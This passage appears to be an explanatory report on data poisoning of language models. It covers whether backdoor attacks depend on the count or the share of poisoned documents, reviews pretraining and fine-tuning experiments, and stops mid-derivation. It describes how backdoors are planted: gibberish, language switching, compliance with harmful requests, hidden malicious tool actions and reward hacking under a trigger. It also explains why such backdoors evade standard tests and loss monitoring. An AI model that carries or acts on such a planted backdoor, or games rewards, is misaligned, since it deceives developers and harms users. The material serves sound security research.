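# How data poisoning vulnerability scales with model size and training set size

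## Poisoned training data and two ways to measure an attack

In a data poisoning attack, someone writes or alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples so that the finished system behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. The subject has become more important with large language models, because developers train them on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. How much poisoned text an attacker needs, and whether that amount grows with the size of the model and its training set, depends a good deal on the unit of measurement.

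### What a language model learns from

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Software first splits the text into units called tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is usually several. The model calculates its predictions using adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there can be billions.

During training, an algorithm compares each of the model's predictions with the token that comes next in the text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Each document affects the finished model only through the small adjustments it causes, which combine with those from every other document. It is therefore natural to expect a large number of good documents to dilute the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

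The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how modern models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns a broad base of information. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or an agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a chosen set of examples; preference training, which favours the outputs that people like better; and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed at a task, such as a correct answer in mathematics.

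An attacker can target either stage. Pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, as the AI company Anthropic points out, so anyone's web page may end up in it. Post-training sets are much smaller and developers often check them by hand, but they may also draw on many human contributors, as NIST notes.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a string of characters. Researchers first demonstrated the attack on image classifiers in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training pictures and gave those pictures a false label, and the classifier then put that label on any picture with the patch. With a language model, the attacker writes documents in which the trigger comes just before the desired behaviour, and ordinary next-token training teaches the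 model to produce that behaviour after the trigger. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so it passes ordinary tests. The trigger has to be rare in everyday use, or users would often set off the behaviour by accident.

Poisoning can also shift a model's ordinary answers without a trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted dialogues that always preferred one product to its rival, or that always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as which of two rivers is longer. They call this belief manipulation. The distinction between belief manipulation and a backdoor isn't perfectly sharp, since the topic of a question, like a trigger, is a feature of the input. In practice, though, a backdoor takes effect only when the trigger appears in a prompt or in a document that the model processes, whereas a manipulated belief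 affects every user who asks about the subject.

The oldest kind of poisoning lowers a model's general quality. NIST calls it availability poisoning and gives spam filters as an example. Attackers sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and filters trained on it began sending legitimate messages to the spam folder. Developers can usually detect such an attack because standard performance measures drop.

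One of the most studied backdoors in pretraining research, called "denial-of-service", makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Despite its name, it differs from availability poisoning because the damage is confined to prompts with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, their poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones. Most of the evidence about scale concerns backdoors of this sort, and measurements for a backdoor can't be assumed to apply to shifted beliefs or general damage without separate experiments.

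### Count and rate

Two numbers describe the size of an attack. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents (in fine-tuning, poisoned examples) in the training data. The poison rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data, by tokens unless stated otherwise. If an attacker plants P documents of average length ℓ in a training set of D tokens in total, then

rate = P × ℓ / D.

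Within a single training run, it makes no difference whether one reports the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned documents, but it matters when the training set size D changes. An attack that requires a fixed rate needs more poisoned documents in proportion to D, while one that requires a fixed number of documents needs a smaller share of the training set as D grows.

So it matters how fast training sets grow, and for a good part of the research literature the size of the model settles that. A developer with a given budget of computation can spend it on a larger model or on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. One of their methods was to fit the model's prediction error, or loss, with a formula:

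L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are about the same, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) for any number of operations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this derivation. With α near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is 20.

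Training on about 20 tokens per parameter is called compute-optimal, or Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their prediction. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The estimated exponents are only approximately equal, but the rule of thumb is that training data should double when model size doubles.

The choice between count and rate matters because larger models usually train on more data. Under compute-optimal training, a model with 600 million parameters trains on about 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trains on about 260 billion. A poison rate of 0.1% then means 12 million poisoned tokens for the small model and 260 million for the large one, nearly 22 times as many. The table converts tokens to documents using 1,680 tokens per document, the average length of the poisoned documents in *Poisoning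 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Its last column uses an arbitrary fixed count of 1,000 documents for comparison.

| Model size and tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens at a 0.1% rate | Documents at a 0.1% rate | Rate with 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, 20 | 12 billion | 12 million | about 7,100 | 0.014% |
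| 13 billion, 20 | 260 billion | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00065% |
| 70 billion, 20 | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 billion | about 833,000 | 0.00012% |
| 8 billion, about 1,900 | about 15 trillion | about 15 billion | about 9 million | 0.000011% |

If attacks need a fixed rate, larger training sets protect the developer, because an attacker would have to supply millions of documents instead of thousands. If attacks need a fixed count, the attacker needs the same number of documents in every row, and the larger training sets offer more places to hide them. The required count could also grow more slowly than the training set. If it rose with the square root of the training set's size, the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 4.7 times as many poisoned documents as the small one, but they would make up a smaller fraction of its training set.

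The last row of the table shows that the training set can grow while model size stays fixed. A small model is cheaper to run, so developers who expect heavy use often train one far past the compute-optimal point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Counting poisoned documents also has a weakness, because documents vary in length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer. Counts from different experiments are therefore comparable only when the documents are roughly similar in length.

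### Why the question stayed hidden

Before late 2025, researchers mostly reported poisoning as a rate, the share of training data that is poisoned. An attacker with a foothold in one large source, such as an online encyclopedia, controls a share of that source, so a rate is the obvious way to express how much of the data they can reach. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work on backdoors concentrated on ratios of 5% or lower for this reason. Souly and colleagues found that studies of post-training also often gave the ratio of poisoned data and left out the absolute number.

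An experiment that holds the poisoning rate fixed cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the rate or on the absolute amount of poison. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data at every model size and trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. The rate and the absolute amount were therefore both the same for every model, so comparing the models cannot separate the two effects. Increasing the data with model size would not have solved this. At a fixed rate, the larger models would have received more poisoned documents, and a successful attack on them would not have shown whether the extra documents were necessary.

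Experiments can separate the two measures by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining and reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some newer work, such as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), reports both measures.

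### When an attack counts as a success

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. One backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made a model switch from English to German, so the attack success rate was the percentage of triggered prompts after which it switched. This rate is not enough on its own, because a model that always wrote German would score 100% without having a backdoor. The researchers therefore also tested whether the model stayed in English on prompts with no trigger and on prompts with a string that only resembled it.

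Gibberish is harder to score, and for this researchers use perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigned the probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability the model assigns to an average token. A perplexity of 100 means the model assigned the typical token a probability of about 1%. Perplexity is far below 100 for fluent prose and far above it for random characters.

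Researchers use perplexity in different ways. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to measure the perplexity of each response and counted those above 100 as gibberish, which again gives an attack success rate. Souly and colleagues compared the average perplexity of responses with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Neither result can be converted into the other, because an average can rise by 50 when every response gets somewhat worse or when a few become pure noise.

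Once a bar for success is set, the threshold count is the smallest number of poisoned examples with which a given attack reliably works in a given setting. It may well change with a different planted behaviour or a stricter bar. Experiments can only narrow it to a range between the counts they test. Souly and colleagues planted 100, 250 or 500 documents. Their gibberish backdoor failed with 100 and worked with 250, so its threshold is above 100 and could be well below 250.

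The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can also be large relative to the training set. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on models that operate software tools, defined success as an attack success rate of 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. Poisoning 49% of the training set did not guarantee a backdoor when the number of poisoned examples was too low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the poisoning rate determines whether an attack succeeds.

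### Three ways to grow

Since the number of parameters and the number of tokens can change separately, the question of scale is really three questions.

The cleanest test of dilution is to increase only the amount of training data and measure how the threshold count changes. This corresponds to a developer training a small model on more and more text.

Before 2022, developers made models larger while keeping the amount of training data roughly the same. Hoffmann and colleagues list four models of 175 to 530 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. A larger model may learn more from each example, in which case an attack would need fewer poisoned examples.

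When model size and training set size grow together, as in compute-optimal training, a constant threshold could have two explanations. The extra data and extra parameters may each make little difference, or their effects may be large but cancel, with the clean data weakening the attack about as much as the larger model's faster learning strengthens it. Souly and colleagues mention both opposing effects. If neither matters much, a small model trained far past 20 tokens per parameter is as exposed as any other, but if the two cancel, that model should be harder to poison, because it gets the extra clean data without the faster learning.

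## The pretraining experiments that found a near-constant count

Separating the effect of the poison count from that of the poison rate takes many pretraining runs, because every change in the amount of clean data requires training a new model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models in what Anthropic described in October 2025 as the largest poisoning study to date. No model received more than 500 poisoned documents, although the largest training set was over 40 times the size of the smallest.

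### Seventy-two models and one backdoor

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and training set. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each of these 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, the starting values for the random choices in training, to see how much the results varied by chance. This produced 72 models.

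The backdoor was the "denial-of-service" attack of Zhang and colleagues, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the planted behaviour largely because they could measure it during pretraining. A model at that stage only continues text and has not yet learned to refuse anything, so it would continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. To measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the researchers would have had to finish pretraining and then put the model through safety training. Backdoors that insert vulnerable code also usually need fine-tuning before anyone can measure them reliably. Gibberish is abnormal for any working language model, so the researchers could test each model at regular intervals and see when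 the backdoor formed.

In each test, the model continued 300 clean text excerpts, once with the trigger added at the end and once without it. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, because the generated text was noticeably worse at that point.

### 100 documents failed and 250 worked

The attack failed in all eight combinations with 100 poisoned documents, and it worked in all eight with 250 and with 500. By the end of training, the successful attacks had raised perplexity by more than 200 on average over the three seeds. That is over four times the threshold for success, so a somewhat stricter threshold would not have changed the outcome. In the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity stayed below about 30 without the trigger and reached several hundred after it, so the probability of a typical token fell from at least 3%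 to a fraction of 1%.

The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest compute-optimal training set and 0.00016% (about one token in 620,000) of the 260 billion in the largest. The table also includes approximate readings from Anthropic's charts for the four compute-optimal models.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Training progress when perplexity began to rise (250 documents) | Final rise, 250 documents | Final rise, 500 documents |
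|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 | 355–460 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410–520 | 355–460 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 | 355–460 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 | 355–460 |

With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and ended with about half the effect of the others, even though the poison made up the largest share of its training set. Dilution would have produced the opposite result, with the smallest model affected most. Larger models did not consistently learn the backdoor sooner, since the 2-billion-parameter model learned it before the two larger ones. With only three seeds per setting, some of these differences may be due to chance. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes almost disappeared.

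Doubling the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 500 made models learn earlier in training to produce gibberish after the trigger, but it did not strengthen the final effect in the three largest models.

A poison rate measured on one size of training set can give too few documents for a smaller set and too many for a larger one. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of attack could work at a rate of 0.001% in models that all trained on 100 billion tokens. For the 600-million model's 12 billion tokens, that rate gives about 71 documents of the length used here, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the 13-billion model, it gives about 1,550 documents, six times the number that was enough. This comparison is rough because the two teams scored gibberish differently.

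### Lining up the runs by documents seen

The final scores show only whether an attack worked by the end of training. To see when each model learned the backdoor, Souly and colleagues also plotted perplexity against the number of poisoned documents the model had probably seen. Because the documents were in random positions, they could estimate this number by multiplying the total count by the fraction of training completed. For example, a model with 250 poisoned documents in its training data has seen about 100 of them when training is 40% complete.

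At any point on this axis, the models have seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The curves started to climb in much the same place for all training set sizes. If clean text diluted the attack, the curves for larger training sets would have started to climb further to the right. Perplexity started to climb after roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion model, and 150 to 250 in the 600-million model.

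The plot also shows that the 13-billion-parameter model's curves for 250 and 500 poisoned documents began to climb at nearly the same number of poisoned documents. After 125 of them, the model had trained on 130 billion tokens in the 250-document setting but only 65 billion in the 500-document setting. Across all the runs with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, these documents were on average between 12 million and about 1 billion tokens apart.

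These curves suggest that the threshold for the larger models is well below 250 poisoned documents, but they don't establish it, since nobody trained a model on a total of, say, 150. A model that has seen 150 of 500 poisoned documents is still early in its training, and it may learn from them differently than a model that sees its 150th and last near the end.

### Changing the data without changing the model

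The results from the four compute-optimal models don't show whether clean data matters little or whether the larger models' faster learning cancels its effect. The runs on half and double the usual data address this by changing the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed.

In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the half-size training set of 6 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0028%. It worked with 250 in the double-size set of 24 billion tokens, a rate of only 0.0018%. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a failure at 0.0008% and a success at 0.0005%. A fixed-rate rule cannot explain these results, because at each model size the attack worked at a lower rate than one at which it had failed.

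A threshold that grows more slowly than the training set is harder to rule out. Suppose the threshold count is proportional to D^γ, where D is the number of training tokens, so that γ = 1 means a fixed rate and γ = 0 means a fixed count. D grows fourfold from the half-size to the double-size training set. The threshold was above 100 documents for the half-size set and no higher than 250 for the double-size set, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5. This limits γ to less than about 0.66, which still permits growth with the square root of the data. Growth that fast looks unlikely, because when plotted against documents seen, the 600-million-parameter model's perplexity began to rise sharply in about the same range for all three training sets. But that range is wide and could hide a small shift.

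The limit on γ is much tighter when model size grows too. D grows 43-fold from the smallest training set (6 billion tokens) to the largest (260 billion), and the threshold again stayed between 100 and 250 documents. So 43^γ must be less than 2.5, which puts γ below about 0.24. The results rule out growth with the square root of D, which would have raised the threshold more than sixfold.

The evidence is therefore strongest for developers who enlarge their models and training sets together. For a small model trained on more and more text, the evidence covers a fourfold range of data, up to 40 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues point out that if clean data weakens the attack even slightly, the constant count implies that larger models are easier to poison.

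### A backdoor that switches language

A gibberish backdoor only has to stop the model from making sense, so Souly and colleagues also tested one that produces a specific behavior, switching from English to German. Like gibberish, this switch can be measured during pretraining, and the score does not depend much on the model's capability.

To save computation, the researchers started from a partly trained model. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training code and snapshots from many stages of training. They resumed training from the snapshot at step 71,000 of 143,000, with poisoned text mixed in. In each poisoned sequence, the text after the trigger continued in German for 300 tokens.

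The researchers trained each model for 300 steps, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Runs at lower rates therefore contained fewer poisoned sequences, with more clean text for each one. When the researchers compared runs after the same number of poisoned sequences, the attack success rates were similar. The count again predicted attack success much better than the poison rate did.

Most of the counts were far above 250. Each training step used 1,024 sequences, so 300 steps used about 307,000. A poisoning rate of 0.1% gives about 307 poisoned sequences, 1% gives about 3,070 and 5% gives about 15,400. The plot of success against poisoned sequences runs to 8,000, and the more detailed plots run to 15,000. The clearest figure comes from a related test in which every sequence in a batch was poisoned. The attack reached a high success rate after four such batches, or 4,096 sequences, whether the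 model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data.

The test of poisoning rates was also narrower than it looks. A run at 0.1% ends after about 307 poisoned sequences, probably long before the backdoor is reliable, so it can confirm that the curves agree at the start but not where the attack succeeds. The runs at 1% and 5% overlap for about 3,000 poisoned sequences, which makes their agreement more informative, but their rates differ only by a factor of five.

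The German backdoor shows that 250 is not a universal number. The count for a particular attack stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it can be in the thousands. The gap between 250 gibberish documents and 4,096 German sequences does not mean that German is 16 times harder to plant. Only 300 of the 2,048 tokens in each sequence were planted German, so the sequences contain about 1.2 million planted tokens, roughly three times the total length of the gibberish documents. Souly and colleagues also found that poison packed densely into batches is less efficient, and they scored the two backdoors on different scales. They reported a similar insensitivity to clean data in fine-tuning.

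Neither attack was noticeable in ordinary use. The poisoned Pythia model kept writing English when there was no trigger. Its scores on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's, so such tests would not have given a developer reason to suspect it.

### What the authors claimed and what the press reported

The from-scratch experiment tested three poison counts and one simple behaviour, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues listed a model with 530 billion, about 40 times as many. None of the 72 models went through post-training to turn it into an assistant. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. In a small simulation of post-training, the German backdoor nearly disappeared.

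The researchers also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so their result is the number that must reach the model. An attacker might have to publish many more if some never enter the training set or a filter removes them. Anthropic considers access to the training data the main obstacle for attackers, ahead of the number of documents. The researchers also conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. They reason that a larger training set offers more places to plant documents while the number required stays about the same, but their experiments measured only the number required.

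Anthropic restricted the finding to "our experimental setup with simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" and added that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* also limited its claim, saying that 250 documents could poison "every model we tested".

Press reports were often less careful. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* opened by claiming that this was true "regardless of model size", although its next sentence gave the range of sizes. In *Fortune*, Nolan (2025) summarised the research as showing that 250 documents can create a backdoor in large language models, without mentioning a size limit.

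Some of the paper's co-authors made the same broad claim as the journalists. Xander Davies and Yarin Gal wrote on their Oxford research group's website that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". The Independent quoted Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute as saying that the number required was "around 250" whatever the size of the model or its training data. Read literally, these statements cover models far larger than any the team trained. "Around 250" also suggests a measured threshold, but the team tried only three counts, and 250 was the smallest that worked for a backdoor that produces gibberish.

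## What added clean data does during fine-tuning

The pretraining experiments varied the clean data at a fixed model size by only a factor of four. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and needs thousands of examples instead of billions of tokens, so researchers can keep the poison count fixed and multiply the clean data by a hundred. In most of these experiments, the extra data makes little difference to whether the backdoor forms, but it can greatly affect whether the backdoor stays hidden. In some experiments from November 2026, the poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

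### A hundredfold increase in clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Most of the training examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers. The rest were harmful requests, half with the trigger and a compliant answer, and half with no trigger and a refusal. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the size of the training set, and the models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

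The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and saw the same pattern, although this model needed more poisoned examples. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models.

The researchers also fine-tuned a version of the English-to-German backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo. The clean examples were questions with English answers, and the poisoned ones were questions followed by the trigger, with German answers. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest set and 0.05% of the largest.

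These results test dilution much more tightly than the pretraining runs did. Suppose again that the threshold count is proportional to D^γ, with D now counted in examples. If the threshold rose from 50 to 90 as the data grew a hundredfold, γ would be about 0.13, and these results make a higher value unlikely. In pretraining, the upper limit for the 600-million-parameter model was 0.66. The new estimate is rough because the researchers ran most settings two or three times and some of the largest only once.

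### A formula for the threshold

To describe the trend, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple mathematical operations for a formula that fits the data. For the Llama model it produced

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the number of examples in the training set and β is the poison count. Each additional poisoned example makes the exponent 0.86^β 14% smaller. With no poison the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 0.86/n, which is practically zero. As β grows, the exponent approaches zero, n to that power approaches 1, and the success rate levels off at 86%. For a training set of 10,000 examples, the formula gives 11% success with 10 poisoned examples, 55% with 20 and 78% with 30.

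Setting ASR to 0.8 gives the number of poisoned examples, β, needed for 80% success. If x stands for 0.86^β, then n^(−x) = 0.8/0.86 = 0.93, and taking logarithms gives x · ln n = 0.072. For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.9, so x is 0.0105 and β is about 30. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.5, so x is 0.0063 and β is about 34. The attacker therefore needs three or four more poisoned examples when the training set is 100 times larger.

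The increase is so small because β grows with the logarithm of ln n, and multiplying n by 100 raises ln n itself by only two thirds. Even squaring the size of the training set, say from 10,000 examples to 100 million, would add fewer than five poisoned examples.

That last figure is an extrapolation, and the formula is not reliable far outside the tested range. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas behave similarly over that range, and that a slightly different selection of data or permitted operations could have led to another one. Their formula for the GPT-3.5 language switch, (2/n)^(0.9^β), puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. Rounding may be responsible, since 0.94 in place of 0.9 would give 54 to 63. For the pretraining runs on Pythia, the search returned a formula without n. The double logarithm is best read as meaning that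 the number of poisoned examples needed is almost flat for training sets between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

### How sharp the threshold is

A formula like this rises smoothly, if steeply, but results from individual training runs can be closer to all-or-nothing. *SilentCall*, published in September 2026, covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor makes a tool-using agent add a hidden malicious action to its ordinary work when a certain condition holds. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half the data.

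The pattern is much less consistent when the same runs are sorted by the share of poison. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs with 25–35% poison but in only 6 of 17 with 35–45%. It took hold in 21 of 24 runs above 55%, but each of those runs also had more than 970 poisoned examples, because every run had at least 795 clean ones. Their high success rate is therefore not clear evidence that the share itself matters.

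This sweep is a weaker test of dilution than the GPT-3.5 runs. The clean data grew only fourfold, and because each run went through its data twice, larger sets also meant more training steps. The researchers ran up to four seeds per combination near the threshold. If two of the four succeed, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, so the researchers could have missed a sizable shift in the threshold.

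Results varied widely with the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were nearly identical, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning. Around these counts, an attack with a given number of poisoned examples succeeds only with some probability, so the threshold is a range rather than a single number.

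Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, looked for a threshold in poisoning through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to that trait. They trained a copy of GPT-2, a small, old language model, to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' false statements. They then used it to generate sequences of random numbers and fine-tuned well-behaved copies of GPT-2 on between 100 and 8,000 of these sequences.

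The rate of sycophantic answers jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94% at around 250 sequences, and it stayed near that level as the researchers added more. Other qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, kept getting worse as the number of sequences grew, especially beyond 500.

The jump may be less abrupt than it looks. Vir and Bhatnagar tested only seven counts, none between 100 and 250, and scored answers with a small program that compares the similarity of sentences, which is a crude measure of sycophancy. Their poisoned training sets also contained no clean examples, so the experiment can show how the effect changes with more poison but not whether clean data dilutes it. It is probably a coincidence that the jump came at 250, the number familiar from pretraining, since the poisoned examples here were short lists of numbers and those in pretraining were 1,680-token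 documents.

### Clean examples tie the behaviour to its trigger

In the SilentCall runs where the backdoor formed, clean data clearly reduced how often the model performed the malicious action on ordinary prompts. Of these 63 runs, 36 had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and in 31 of those 36 the model performed the action on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. The other 27 runs had more poisoned than clean examples, and only 7 of them stayed at or below 2%. Among the 63 runs, the median rate was 94% with 795 clean examples and 0.3% with 3,181.

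This may be because of how the researchers made the poisoned examples. They copied each one from a clean conversation, changed the condition in its context and inserted the malicious action. The clean version contains the same kind of request but neither the condition nor the action. When clean examples are scarce, training does little to teach the model that the action depends on the condition, so the model learns to take the action on any request. Users would soon notice that. Adding clean data helps the attacker by limiting the action to requests where the condition is present, and it doesn't remove the backdoor.

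Clean data can, however, remove the effect of poison that has no trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice. Training on this narrow subject makes a model broadly "misaligned", meaning that it gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Qwen3-8B did so 19–25% of the time. When the researchers mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples, the figure fell to 3–6%, about the same as before any fine-tuning. When they added a trigger to the 1,500 examples and used the same amount of clean data, the model gave misaligned answers 49–54% of the time with the trigger and 3–5% of the time without it.

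Each of these settings had only two runs, but the differences are large. Clean data seems to protect a model only if it contradicts the poison. Ordinary answers to ordinary questions contradict a general tendency to give bad answers, but not a tendency that applies only when the trigger is present, because the trigger never appears in the clean data.

### Poison that works only when diluted

The poison in the financial advice experiment was potent without any clean data, but most of the paper by Clarke and colleagues is about poison that is nearly harmless without it.

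Their main experiment again uses subliminal learning. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request contained a particular first name, which served as the trigger. The replies were lists of digits with no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German, with or without the name. The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never when it didn't.

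A larger training set also means more training steps, so the researchers trained another copy on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps. That copy still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models on obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, which can lead a model to write like someone from the 19th century. They also trained a small image classifier to read handwritten digits as sevens when a white patch appeared in the corner. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B and the classifier on triggered inputs.

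| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Success without added clean data | Clean examples added | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Digits read as sevens | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

The persona figures are probably too high. When a person checked 220 responses that the automatic judge had counted as successes, about 56% showed a coherent 19th-century persona, and many of the others had only scattered archaic phrases. The digit results are for digit classes that never carried the patch in training, so they measure how far the backdoor spreads beyond the patched examples.

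The most worrying case involves reward hacking, in which a model games the stated measure of success instead of doing the task properly. Developers sometimes train on examples of reward hacking together with an instruction that asks for it, hoping the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. Clarke and colleagues used this technique, known as inoculation prompting, and treated the instruction as the trigger. Each training set had 970 examples. When all were poisoned, 7% of the model's answers under the instruction were misaligned, compared with 4% before training. When only 194, or one fifth, were poisoned and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 16%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed below 5%. The researchers measured each run at its worst point in training, which inflates the rates by perhaps one percentage point.

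Not all clean data strengthens the effect of the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 7% with poison alone and 16% with matching clean examples added. Replacing those examples with general instructions gave 10%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6%. In the German experiment, adding only general instructions had no effect, while mixing them with clean number lists weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. Clean examples strengthen the poison most when they closely resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger and the planted behaviour, though the reward-hacking result with general instructions suggests that a looser match can still be enough.

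Adding clean data does not help the attacker indefinitely. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it answered in German, and 400 had no effect. With 500 poisoned lists, raising the number of clean lists from 50,000 to 200,000 reduced the highest success rate from 16% to 2% or less, probably because most training steps then included no poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked even among 400,000 clean ones.

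These results come from the digit classifier and two other small models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other, Gemma-3-4b-it, with 4 billion. In nearly all runs, the researchers trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. When they adjusted all of Gemma's parameters, the German backdoor formed in all nine runs but later vanished in six. They did not test pretraining or the full fine-tuning of larger models. Even so, the results mean that a developer who tests suspicious data by training a model on that data alone may see nothing wrong.

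### Credit to the task or to the trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two inputs, one for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. The planted behaviour has strength θ in the poisoned examples and zero in the clean ones. Training attributes the behaviour partly to the task, with weight t, and partly to the trigger, with weight g.

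In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together. Any division in which t + g = θ fits them equally well, so the poison alone cannot settle which input is responsible. The tie-breaker is a penalty on large changes to the model, which is what makes this "ridge" regression. The task takes up most of the prompt and the reply, while the trigger is a single name. A small change to how the model treats the task therefore has as much effect as a large change to how it treats the name. With P poisoned examples, training looks for the t and g that minimise

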